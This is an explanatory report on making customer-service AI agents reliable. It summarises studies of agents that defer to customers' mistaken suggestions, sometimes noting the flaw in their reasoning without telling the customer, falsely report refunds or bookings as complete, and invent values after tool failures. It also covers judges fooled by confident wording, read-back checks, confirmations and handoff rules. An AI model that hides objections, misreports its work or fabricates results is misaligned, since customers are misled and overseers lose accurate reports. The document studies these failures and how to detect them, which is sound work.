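Customers often suggest a solution that won't solve their problem. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, added such suggestions to the airline, shop and phone-company tasks from τ²-bench. For example, an airline customer might say they remember that an upgrade to business class would fix everything. The database and the correct final state stayed the same, and the simulated customer was told to accept the agent's guidance if the agent objected.

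The table shows each model's success rate on the original tasks and then with the mistaken suggestion.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% → 64% | 89% → 79% | 93% → 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% → 52% | 90% → 78% | 88% → 76% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90% → 42% | 88% → 67% | 97% → 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% → 44% | 85% → 59% | 97% → 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% → 42% | 81% → 54% | 92% → 66% |

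Every model did much worse on the airline tasks, even though one objection would have been enough. In the reasoning they wrote before replying, the Gemini models noted the flaw or the relevant rule about 92% of the time, but in 23% to 34% of those cases, depending on the model, they never told the customer. An objection that appears in the reasoning but not in the reply is the clearest sign in a trajectory that the agent gave way.

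Wu and colleagues also tested customers who kept insisting until the agent explained why the suggestion was unhelpful. They report that this made performance worse, but the extra effect was small compared with that of the first mention of the mistaken idea. On the 50 airline tasks, the three Gemini models failed two, one and zero more tasks when the customer insisted.

Some of the failures are debatable. In one shop conversation, a customer wanted to change the colour of some T-shirts, then decided to cancel the order instead. The agent repeated the refund amount, $2,772.44, and cancelled the order after the customer confirmed. The test counted this as giving way to bad advice, but a real customer is entitled to change their mind. Ideally, the agent would have mentioned that the colour change was still possible and then followed the customer's decision. So the figures in the table probably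 overstate how often agents do something a customer would regret.

A general warning about misleading suggestions reduced the relative drop across all three sets of tasks from 26.5% to 7.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 25.9% to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company can run the same kind of test by adding a plausible mistake to its own tasks, then checking whether the agent corrects it and still reaches the correct outcome.

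### Gaps in the surrounding software

Some failures persist whichever model the company uses. If an order record is out of date, even a model that reads it correctly will give the wrong answer. If the agent has no handoff tool, it can't transfer the conversation, whatever it tells the customer. Engineers can find these problems by comparing tool results with the company's records as they stood at the time, and by checking which tools the model could use.

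Missing records are particularly risky. Lin and colleagues reran three of their combinations on 43 of the cases with one decisive record unavailable, and the agents still took the action in about half of the runs. They were much more cautious when the record was present but contradicted the request. A company could have its software block an action when a required record is missing, so that the check does not depend on the model detecting the gap. An agent may also invent an answer when a tool fails.

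The agents became more cautious when the person making the request claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. One agent acted in 23 of the 43 cases without this claim and in only six with it. The claim may have made the agents more cautious by drawing attention to the missing record, although the results on mistaken customers might suggest the opposite effect. The effect of a customer's statement evidently depends on what it is about, so a company should test several kinds of statement.

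The same model can also get different results when the software around it changes. Lin and colleagues ran each of five models on 570 cases, once with software associated with that model and once with software common to all five. GLM-5.2 completed 28.6% of the cases with its own software and 35.4% with the common software, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better with its own. The differences for the other three models could be due to chance.

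Temporary faults also cause variation. In Gupta's tests, agents sometimes gave up when a system rejected their requests for coming too often, instead of waiting and trying again. They succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with this kind of error and in 79 of 80 with timeouts. That difference is too small to show which fault is worse, but Gupta also observed agents closing support tickets that they should have escalated. For lookups, ordinary software can do the waiting and retrying instead of the model.

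### The two-order request

Suppose the customer with two open orders writes to the shop on Monday, and the agent asks which order they mean. On Tuesday, another customer in the same position sends the same message. This time the agent asks for the new address but doesn't ask which order it applies to. It then tries to change the address for the running shoes, gets an error because the shop has already packed them, and tells the customer that it's too late. The desk lamp, which could still have gone to the new address, goes to the old one.

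The trajectories first differ in substance just after the agent receives the list of orders. An engineer should check that list before replaying anything. If it contained only the shoes, the identity check may have given the agent access to that order alone. The shop would then need to change the access rules or have the agent ask about other orders.

If both orders were on the list, the engineer can run that step 100 times. Suppose the agent asks which order the customer means in 80 runs and guesses in 20. The engineer can then rerun the step at temperature zero. If the agent now asks every time, sampling caused the guesses, and a lower temperature would make them rarer. If it still sometimes guesses, the engineer can compare runs at quiet and busy times to look for numerical differences.

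But suppose the agent guesses in all 100 runs. The engineer could replace "my order" with "my desk lamp order". If the agent then succeeds, that would show that it can change an address when the request identifies the order, and that its weakness is in recognising ambiguity. The shop can't rely on customers to be that precise, so it should add a rule telling the agent to ask which order the customer means whenever more than one is open. If the rule already exists in a separate document, the next test is to put it directly in the input.

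The customer may also have written, "I think the shoes haven't shipped yet." The engineer can delete that sentence and run the step again. If the agent now asks which order the customer means, it had deferred to the customer's belief even though the order list showed that belief was wrong. If the agent still guesses, the sentence wasn't the cause.

### What a better model can fix

The newer GPT-5.5 found the rules it needed with fewer searches than GPT-5.2, and Sierra reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was less prone than Opus 4.6 to take actions nobody had requested. Better models should also make fewer errors with tools, ambiguous requests and long conversations.

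Newer models have improved less evenly at handling customers who are mistaken. Gemini 3.7 Flash held up better than Gemini 3.5 Flash in the shop and phone-company tasks, but both fell to 42% on the airline tasks. A company that changes models to handle such customers better should test the new model on the mistakes its own customers make.

The company has to fix stale records, missing tools, contradictory policies and software that drops part of a conversation. It can usually set the model's temperature too. Numerical differences depend on whoever runs the servers, often the model's provider, so the company may only be able to measure them.

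A new model can also behave differently with software that worked well with the old one. Hydari and Iqbal recommend controlled reruns before release to check for changes in behaviour. A company can build these checks by saving each conversation in which it has diagnosed a failure and replaying it whenever it changes the model, instructions or tools.

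## Catching agents that report success falsely

If an agent writes "Your refund has been processed" when no refund exists, the customer leaves and nobody at the company has a reason to investigate. If the agent had said it couldn't process the refund, the customer could have asked for a person, tried again or complained. Instead, the customer may not notice the problem until a bank statement arrives weeks later. Daniel Fisk Bennett would not have learned that his Facebook case number might be invented if he hadn't asked the chatbot.

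False reports of success can also make an agent look better than it is. If a company counted every conversation without a handoff or a follow-up message as resolved, it would count these failures as successes.

### How often agents do it

Laksh Advani of the University of Colorado measured how often agents falsely report success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, published in June 2026. Advani collected 9,876 τ²-bench conversations from Sierra's public leaderboard. Eight models produced them, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed the task in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of those they claimed in their last message to have completed an action. That is about 36% of failures and 6% of all conversations.

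| Tasks | Conversations | Failures | False success, share of failures | False success, share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Phone company | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

Elsewhere, the study gives ranges of up to 52% for the airline and shop tasks, but only the percentages in this table fit the total of 616. In another 753 failures, the agent either admitted it couldn't finish or passed the customer to a human. The remaining 361 were ambiguous.

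The share of failures that ended in false success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A model that rarely fails can have a high share and still produce few false successes, so these figures don't show which model would mislead the most customers. Extra reasoning doesn't guarantee honesty. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it replies, but when it falsely reported success, it tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

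### What the labels count

Advani used software to search the last message of each failed conversation for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", and phrases that admit failure, such as "I cannot". A message with only the first kind counted as false success. The label therefore shows that the agent claimed completion in a conversation graded as a failure, but not that the claim itself was untrue.

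Suppose an airline owes a passenger $200 for a delay, but the agent refunds $100 and writes, "Your refund of $100 has been processed." The statement is true, but the conversation counts as false success because the agent reported completion and the task failed. The same would happen if the agent made the right refund but missed a second request. A company would want to catch both errors, but they need a different remedy from a refund that never happened.

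A faulty answer key can cause a correct conversation to be counted as a false success. When experts reviewed 112 runs of the τ²-bench shop tasks for *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, they found eight correct runs that the test had marked as failures. If that agent's recorded failure rate was about the same as that of the agents in Advani's shop data (22% of runs), those eight would be roughly a third of its recorded failures.

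The phrase lists cause errors in both directions. "It has been a pleasure helping you" contains a completion phrase, though it doesn't say that the task was done. "I am sorry for the wait. Your refund has been processed" would count as ambiguous, because "I am sorry" is on the list of failure phrases. Still, a human reviewer who read 200 of the failed conversations agreed with 92 of 100 false-success labels and 91 of 100 honest-failure labels. This suggests the phrases are a good guide to how a conversation ended, but the reviewer did not check whether the failing grades were right.

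Advani also found false success in AppWorld, a test where the labels don't depend on phrases. Agents use apps for tasks such as payments and shopping, then record "success" or "fail" in a database. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agents had recorded "success" in 76%. That percentage is weak evidence about current customer-service agents, because the test used older models, such as GPT-4o, and Advani kept only the two agent designs that sometimes recorded "fail". But the result makes it unlikely that false success is just a product of the phrase lists. The 616 cases are best read as failed tasks that the agent presented as complete, including an unknown number in which the stated action did happen.

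### The phone-company result

The very low rate on the phone-company tasks suggests that independent checking helps. The simulated customers in those tasks have their own tools, so if the agent says mobile data is working again when it isn't, they can check the phone and say so. A shop customer has no such tool and must take the agent's word that it issued a refund.

But the result comes from one simulated business with only 15 false successes, and Advani presents it as a hypothesis. The grading also differed, because an airline or shop agent could make a refund, report it truthfully and still fail for leaving out a required fact, while the phone-company grade depended mainly on whether the service worked. Faulty answer keys may have inflated the airline and shop rates too. A better test would run the same shop tasks twice, once with a customer who can open the order page and once with a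 customer who can't.

### Language-model judges and a word-based classifier

A busy company has too many conversations for people to read them all, so many companies use a second language model, called a judge, to check whether the agent succeeded. Advani compared five judges with a much simpler classifier that counts words and two-word phrases and learns from labelled examples which ones are typical of false success.

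The comparison uses a measure called AUROC. Each detector gives every conversation a suspicion score, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge, best result | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, given the expected actions | 0.63 |
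| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, agent's last message removed | 0.64 |
| Word-based classifier, trained on airline and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Word-based classifier, new tasks in businesses it had trained on | 0.83 to 0.85 |

No judge scored above 0.65 with any set of instructions. One reason is that successful conversations usually end with a confident message, so the judges treated confidence as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges gave confidently worded conversations suspicion scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than conversations with an admission of failure, regardless of the outcome.

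This can't be the whole explanation, because deleting the last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64 and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. Errors in the grades probably lower the judges' scores too. A judge gets marked wrong if it correctly approves a conversation that has a faulty answer key, whereas the classifier trains on the same grades and can learn to reproduce their errors. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in the grades rather than better detection of false success.

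Advani reports that when each method could flag 10% of conversations for human review, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test conversations but about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could catch only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of conversations. AUROC is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and it still clearly favours the classifier, which scored 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

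If 1,000 conversations included 70 false successes, employees who read the 100 the classifier rated most suspicious would find about 50 false successes and miss about 20. That is accurate enough for choosing which conversations to review, but not for reopening cases automatically. A company would also need labelled examples from its own business. With 50 to 100 examples of each kind, the simplest classifier's score on a new business rose from about 0.69 to between 0.79 and 0.83.

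### Asking judges narrower questions

Judges can do better when their instructions direct them to specific evidence. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) built a simulated support desk and inserted a single error into each of a set of correct conversations. In 200 cases the error left the final reply unchanged, for example when the agent issued a refund without checking that the order qualified. A small model that saw only the request and the reply flagged the faulty and correct versions equally often, because the text it read was identical. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 errors and none of 100 correct conversations.

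However, that judge was poor at checking the reply, flagging only 9 of 50 cases in which Mohammadi had added a promise that nothing in the conversation supported. A company that has a judge check every tool call can't assume the judge will also compare the agent's claims with those calls.

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea had more success with this comparison. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that clicked "Pay" on a flight-booking site and reported seeing a message that the payment was complete, although the page still showed the payment form. The agent then added two "confirmed" flights to a calendar and told the user the booking was complete.

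Baek and colleagues used a judge that answered yes-or-no questions written for each task. In one case, an agent wrote in a welcome email to a new employee that the staff handbook was attached, and the judge detected that the tool call contained no attachment. They report that the judge generally caught such false claims, but they give no rate.

The three studies used different tasks and models, so they don't prove that specific questions explain the better results. Even so, a company that uses a judge has good reason to ask it "Does a tool result show a refund of $54.04 on this order?" instead of "Did the agent complete the task?"

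Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity while it works. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a simple detector on this activity in three small open models. On average, its AUROC was 0.086 higher than the best language-model judge's. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't see this activity.

### Errors that look like results

An agent may also make a false report because a tool returned an unusable result. The tool's failure is signalled if the result carries an explicit error status, and unsignalled if the status is "ok" but the value is missing, damaged or out of date.

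In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 test items for 16 invented company systems, including banking and orders. Each item asked for a fact that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and the tool always failed. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or gave a false reason for refusing, such as "I am not able to access account balances" when the tool exists to do that. Their main analysis covers the 688 items that asked for something within the tool's stated purpose.

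They used a prompt resembling one a company might use in service, which told the model to base its answer on the tool's result. With it, 14.10% of answers were dishonest, and the rate depended strongly on how the tool failed:

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | error | 0% |
| Value cut off | ok | 3.5% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Needed field missing | ok | 14.0% |
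| Out-of-date or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Garbled value, such as "#Zx!!" | ok | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |

The dishonest answers vary in how much harm they could do. Repeating "#Zx!!" as the balance counts the same as inventing a balance of $4,182.30, but a customer would notice the garbled text and might believe the invented figure. The zero rate comes from 172 items, so the true rate could still be 1% or 2%. With a more neutral prompt, one answer in 86 was dishonest for each type of signalled error.

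Sethi and colleagues then added what they describe as a single sentence to the prompt. It required the model to begin with either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and to use `FAILED` whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. The share of dishonest answers fell from 14.10% (97 items) to 0.87% (six items). When the prompt told the model to verify the result but gave it no failure status to report, 6.54% of answers were still dishonest.

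Ordinary software can read the status line and stop the agent from continuing after a failure. But every tool in this experiment failed, so the results don't show how often the model would wrongly report a failure after a tool returned a correct value. A company should test that before adding the sentence, because an agent that rejects valid order records would be of little use.

The main model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older small model. The other three were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, so the experiment provides little evidence about the best current agents.

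*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested two newer models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two older Llama models. The agents worked with files, databases and web services in 2,100 runs with a planned fault, and could often reach the answer another way. In 17.3% of these runs, they gave a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 and 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

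Agents gave false answers most often when they received partial data, in 38.3% of those runs. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. A customer-service agent could make the same mistake if the order system returned only one of a customer's two orders, because no error message would prompt it to check again.

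When a tool signalled an error, agents gave false answers in about 6% to 15% of runs, depending on the error, compared with zero in the earlier study. The two results may not conflict, because these tasks were longer and the grading also counted ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong calculation after the agent had found the data elsewhere. A separate experiment varied only the content of the tool's result. DeepSeek-V4 gave false answers in 25% of runs after partial data and in none after an explicit message that the data was unavailable. For the smallest Llama model, the figures were 37% and 33%. Clear error messages evidently help some models much more than others.

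A general instruction never to invent values reduced false answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it did not reduce them when the data was partial, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent can't report missing rows if it can't detect they are missing.

Neither study tested the most capable models of late 2026. A company's software can check data before passing it to any model, and report many failures that would otherwise go unsignalled. It can return an error if a balance isn't a number, a required field is empty, or the order list is shorter than the stored count. Sethi and colleagues expect these checks to reduce dishonest answers but haven't tested whether they do.

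### Reading the record back

The most direct way to catch a false report of success is to read the record after every write action and compare it with what should have changed. Reading the conversation isn't enough because, as *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains, a judge that sees only the text can't check the database. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a test of agents that operate desktop software, code that read the application's state agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language-model judge agreed on 95.

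Having ordinary software do the check is safer than asking the agent. In *Soteria* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one rule in 21 of 43 tasks, most often by writing a file without checking it. When software enforced the rules, there were no violations.

For the desk lamp in the two-order example, the check would work like this:

1. The software stores what the customer confirmed, which is order 4432 and the new address.
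2. The agent makes the tool call that changes the address.
3. The software reads order 4432 from the database and compares its address with the stored one.
4. The software tells the agent that the change is confirmed, absent or still uncertain.

The third answer is necessary because some systems take time to show a change. A database may keep several copies of a record, and the software may read one that hasn't yet received the new address. The software can wait and read again, and the agent can tell the customer that the change is still pending.

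The comparison also has to cover the details, because a refund record may exist but show the wrong amount, or the system may have saved only part of a change. The expected amount should come from the company's rules. If it came from an agent that had wrongly calculated $100, the check would approve a $100 refund to a customer who was due $200.

Reading the record back also helps prevent duplicate refunds, which can happen when an agent retries a request that timed out but still went through. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) had software check the record first and retry only if the change was missing. Each request also had an identifier, so that a system receiving it twice could carry it out only once.

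Mansoor and colleagues tested this with a small Gemini model on two simulated office tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, where 35% of actions timed out and other faults were also common, duplicate actions fell from 72% to 20% of runs on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. Each condition had only 25 runs, and the researchers made faults far more common than a working business would tolerate, so a company shouldn't expect the same percentages. The remaining duplicates show that the check can still fail, for instance when it reads an outdated copy.

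A check that runs only after a write action will miss an agent that tells the customer "all done" without making a tool call. The software also has to compare the agent's closing message with the list of confirmed changes, and hold back any message that claims a change not on the list. For common actions such as refunds, the company can avoid this comparison by having ordinary software write the confirmation, taking the amount and order number from the record.

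## Deciding what the agent may do without a person

Reading a record back catches a wrong refund only after the agent has made it, when the money may already be gone. A company therefore has to decide beforehand which actions the agent may take alone, which need the customer's agreement and which need an employee.

### Sorting actions by cost and reversibility

The company starts by listing every write action its tools allow. For each one, it estimates what a mistake would cost and whether anyone could undo it. The shop with the desk lamp might arrive at this list, in which the amounts are invented:

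| Action | Cost of a mistake | Can the shop undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the address on an unpacked order | A few dollars | Yes, until the warehouse packs it | Agent, once the customer confirms |
| Refund up to $100 | Up to $100 | Sometimes, by asking for the money back | Agent, once software has checked the order and the customer confirms |
| Refund more than $100 | Hundreds of dollars | Sometimes | Employee |
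| Change the account's email address | Possibly the whole account | Often not | Software, with an employee for customers who fail the check |
| Delete an account | Order history and store credit | No | Employee |

Having employees approve every action would be safer but expensive. Suppose a review costs $4 in staff time and the reviewer spots every mistake. Reviewing every action of one kind then saves money only if the agent's error rate is higher than $4 divided by the cost of a mistake. For a $60 mistake, the threshold is 6.7%. For a stolen account that costs $5,000 to put right, it is 0.08%. So a company could reasonably let an agent with a 1% error rate take the first kind of action without review, but not the second.

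Sometimes a company can make an action easier to undo. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen asks whether engineers could make irreversible actions impossible for an agent, or at least force it to escalate them. Delaying an action can partly achieve this. The software blog tianpan.co (2026) describes a pattern called staged commit, in which the agent proposes a change, the system holds it, and a person or an automatic check releases it. A shop that held refunds for an hour could cancel mistaken ones without having to ask customers for the money back. But a delay can also do harm, since an airline that holds a rebooking for an hour may lose the seat.

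### Checking identity and eligibility in code

Before the agent changes an order, ordinary software should check who the customer is, whether the order is theirs and whether the policy allows the change. Leaving these checks to the model is cheaper but less dependable.

These checks can be quick. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested guards that inspect an agent's action before it runs and need no extra call to a model. They turned silent errors, where a wrong action appears to succeed, into visible failures that the agent could recover from. The study tested the guards on computer commands and file edits, so it doesn't show how many wrong refunds they would stop.

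Code is most useful where a customer could simply claim to qualify. In one airline task from the audit in *SABER*, a passenger says someone has already approved a cancellation by phone. The original answer key had the agent look up the booking and stop, while the corrected key has it go on to cancel the booking. If experts can disagree about this, a model probably can't settle it consistently. Software could look for a recorded approval and send the passenger to an employee if there isn't one.

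The software that checks identity also has to work, as Meta's account of the Instagram breach shows, but even correct software will refuse some honest customers. Someone who has lost access to an old email account can't receive a verification code there, and needs an employee who can accept other proof. Without that option, the company makes fewer wrong changes but locks these customers out.

### Asking the customer to confirm

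Asking the customer to confirm mainly guards against misunderstanding. If the agent has picked the running shoes but the customer meant the lamp, the customer can object before anything changes.

*SABER*, a paper by Amazon researchers, compared the number of actions in each run with the number in a successful run of the same task. Each extra or missing write action, meaning one that changes the database, cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the tasks. Each extra or missing lookup cut them by at most 19%. Part of this difference is built into the test, because an unnecessary write action usually leaves the database in the wrong final state and an unnecessary lookup doesn't. Write actions made up only 14% to 18% of the agents' steps, so a safeguard on them can leave most of the conversation alone.

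Their safeguard, also called SABER, adds an auxiliary model that works alongside the agent:

- Before a write action, it restates the tool call in plain language and asks the customer to confirm.
- It adds a short reminder of the relevant rules to the agent's input.
- It summarises earlier parts of the conversation and keeps the ones most relevant to the customer's latest message.

The researchers ran each model three times on the corrected tasks, with and without the safeguard:

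| Model | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% → 78.2% | 66.9% → 77.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% → 80.3% | 82.3% → 81.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% → 82.0% | 81.4% → 83.0% |

Qwen, the weakest model, gained the most. Claude's fall on the shop tasks and GPT-5's rise each amount to less than two tasks, so either could be chance. Companies using the much stronger models of late 2026 should expect smaller gains than Qwen's, at least on tasks this simple.

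With Qwen, the researchers also tested the first two parts separately. On the airline tasks, confirmations alone raised the score from 58.0% to 68.7%, reminders alone raised it to 68.0%, and both together raised it to 78.7%. On the shop tasks, the score was about 81% with either one alone but only 77.7% with both. Adding safeguards doesn't always improve results, so companies should test each one on their own tasks.

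All the confirmations came from simulated customers with precise instructions about what they wanted. A real customer in a hurry may type "yes" without reading. Customers also have no reason to object to an overly generous refund, so confirmation can't replace the eligibility check. SABER runs the agent's next action directly after the customer's reply, even if the customer rejected the first proposal. A shop would do better to ask again, because the corrected action could also be wrong.

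OpenAI's tests of Operator also support asking for confirmation, which cut its errors by 90%, but Operator bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs without asking him to confirm. A company's own software should therefore enforce the step. It can store the customer's answer with the exact order number, amount and address, and refuse any write action that doesn't match. The customer then has to send one more message per change. For a reversible change with an obvious meaning, such as adding a delivery note, a company could reasonably skip the confirmation.

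### Setting conditions for handoff

A company can let the agent hand over to a person when it is unsure. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* tested 12 models in simulated tasks and found that agents behaved more safely when they could quit. But most agents in the Princeton tests were confident even when they were wrong, so a company can't rely on them to escalate.

A company can still let the agent ask for help, but it should also have software force a handoff under conditions such as these:

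- The customer asks for a person.
- The customer fails the identity check twice.
- The action exceeds the agent's limit, or a record it depends on is missing.
- The customer reports fraud or a break-in to the account.
- The agent sends the same reply twice.

Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, recommends guaranteeing that a person handles fraud claims, security events and every non-delivery. Including every non-delivery seems too broad for a shop. If the courier's record shows that a parcel was lost, software can establish that the customer is owed a refund, and waiting for an employee only delays it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) identifies disputed transactions, debts, legal rights and healthcare as matters where endless automated replies are especially harmful.

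Evidence from live service is scarcer than evidence from tests, and much of it concerns failed handoffs to a person. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* describes a PayPal customer, Amy Pollick, who asked for help after hackers emptied her account. PayPal's AI assistant said it couldn't process the request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes" four times, and each time it repeated the offer word for word.

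A rule against repeated replies would have caught the loop but would not have repaired a broken connection to the staff queue. Software should treat a handoff like any other write action and check that a person or a queue has accepted the case. If nobody is available, the agent should give the customer a time for a call instead of promising an immediate connection.

An employee who takes over from the agent needs the full record of its messages and actions, or at least a list of what the customer asked for, what the agent changed and what it promised. The agent should also stop making changes once the handoff begins. One shop task in the *SABER* audit required the agent to return a customer's items and then transfer the customer to an employee. The auditors deleted the return because the employee would otherwise have taken over after an irreversible change.

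Making it easy to reach a person can require a lot of staff. TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026) reports that 93% of callers to the information line in Riverside, California, chose a person over an optional AI service. That figure doesn't show whether the AI could have helped them, and people calling a city office may differ from people tracking a parcel. Still, a company planning its staffing shouldn't assume that only customers with difficult problems will ask for a person.

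### When a check pays for itself

In addition to fixed rules, a company can add a check that flags suspicious write actions for an employee to review. Whether the check saves money depends on how often it and the agent are wrong. The following figures are illustrative, not from a real company.

An agent makes 30,000 write actions a month. Of these, 1% are wrong, and each error costs $60. The check catches 80% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct actions. Each review costs $4, and the reviewer is always right.

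| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that reach customers | 300 | 60 |
| Cost of those errors | $18,000 | $3,600 |
| Wrong actions reviewed | 0 | 240 |
| Correct actions reviewed | 0 | 1,485 |
| Cost of reviews | $0 | $6,900 |
| Total | $18,000 | $10,500 |

The check saves $7,500 a month, even though about 86% of the flagged actions are correct. That means 1,485 customers wait for a review they didn't need, and the table includes no dollar value for their time. Reviewing all 30,000 actions would cost $120,000.

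As the agent improves, the check has fewer errors to catch but still flags 5% of correct actions. If the error rate is p, the check saves 0.8 × $60 × p, or $48p, per action. Reviews cost $4 × [0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)], or $3p + $0.20, per action. The savings equal the review cost when $45p = $0.20, so p is about 0.44%. Below that rate, the reviews cost more than the errors they prevent.

If the check wrongly flagged 1% of correct actions instead of 5%, it would be worth using at much lower error rates, down to about 0.09%. Reducing false flags may therefore be more worthwhile than catching more errors.

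Rare, severe errors can also justify a check that loses money on ordinary ones. At an error rate of 0.2%, the agent makes 60 errors a month. The check prevents $2,880 of losses but costs $6,180 in reviews, so it loses $3,300 a month. Now suppose that one error a year gives a stranger access to a customer's account. If the check has the same 80% chance of catching that error, it breaks even when the error would cost about $50,000. This estimate depends on the 80% figure, and a check that reliably catches wrong refund amounts may often miss hijacked accounts, so a company should test it separately on severe errors.

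### Release thresholds and wider access

The company should set its release thresholds before it sees the test results, because it is tempting to decide afterwards that the score was good enough. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which advises a US standards agency, points out that aircraft systems have to meet different reliability targets depending on how serious a failure would be. Similarly, a customer-service agent could have one maximum error rate for address changes and a much lower one for account recovery. The comment also suggests that an agent with 90% accuracy might be suitable for assisting an employee but not for working alone.

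A natural benchmark for the agent is the error rate of the company's own staff. If employees get 2% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 1% wrong, customers will face more errors if the company doesn't release the agent. The company may first have to measure its staff's error rate, using the same rules and kinds of request as for the agent.

The number of test runs limits how reliable a company can claim its agent is. A test of 299 runs can rule out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence only if every run succeeds, and one error raises the number needed to about 470. Stricter thresholds can take thousands of runs, which is one reason to control the most dangerous actions with fixed rules instead of relying on a test score.

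Access can then widen in stages:

1. The agent drafts each tool call while an employee handles the case independently, and the company compares the two.
2. The agent makes the call, but it takes effect only after an employee approves it.
3. The agent acts alone for a small share of customers, with a low limit on refunds.
4. The company raises the share and the limits, one type of action at a time.

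Going straight to full access would save staff time sooner. The first stage saves none, and rare actions can take a long time to get through it. If the company gets ten requests a day to change an account email, it needs a month to collect about 300 cases. In the second stage, an employee who has approved 200 correct proposals in a row may stop reading new ones. To check for this, the company can insert a few deliberately wrong proposals and see whether anyone rejects them. When it changes the model or the tools, it should move the affected actions back at least one stage.

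### Sampling conversations after release

Tests miss problems that only real customers produce, so the company has to keep reading conversations. Small samples are an unreliable way to detect a rise in errors. Suppose employees review 300 of the 30,000 write actions each month. They would find three errors on average if the error rate were 1%, and six if it doubled to 2%. But they would also find six or more in about 8% of months at the 1% rate, and three or fewer in about 15% of months at the 2% rate. Reviewing 3,000 actions would clearly distinguish the two rates, but at $4 per review it would cost $12,000 a month.

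Automatically reading records back costs little, covers every action and shows when a change didn't happen. Employees can then concentrate on questions of judgement, such as whether a refund was justified. They should read some conversations because the customer complained, got in touch again or disputed a charge, and others at random, because only the random ones give a fair error rate.

Having a second model read the conversations is cheaper but can give false reassurance. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with a software check of the final state in 99 simulated shop conversations. The two agreed on 74% of them, but most of the agent's runs passed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Their agreement was only 0.09 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect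 agreement. The model might legitimately notice things the software doesn't check, but a company can't substitute one for the other.

The same study also broke its agent on purpose to see whether its tests would detect the damage. It reversed the rule for escalating cases and removed the tool for exchanging delivered items. None of the 50 automatically written shop scenarios mentioned the exchange tool in its grading criteria. A company can deliberately break a copy of its own system in the same way, and check that every write action appears in at least one test.

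### The incentive to keep customers away from staff

Everything so far assumes that the company wants to find its errors. Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, argues that most large firms don't run customer service to serve customers, and that a company that replaces a person with AI usually doesn't care whether the job is done well. This is a writer's opinion about motives, which are hard to test. The financial incentive is easier to establish. *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on customer-service chatbots, notes that "everybody hates" the chatbots but that using one instead of hiring a person saves money.

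The cost example shows how the incentive works even in a company that doesn't want to mistreat anyone. Suppose customers bear half of each $60 loss, because they never notice the wrong refund or give up trying to correct it. The company then loses $30 per error, and its monthly costs are $9,000 without the check and $8,700 with it. The check prevents $14,400 of losses a month but saves the company only $300, so a manager could easily decide that it isn't worth the trouble.

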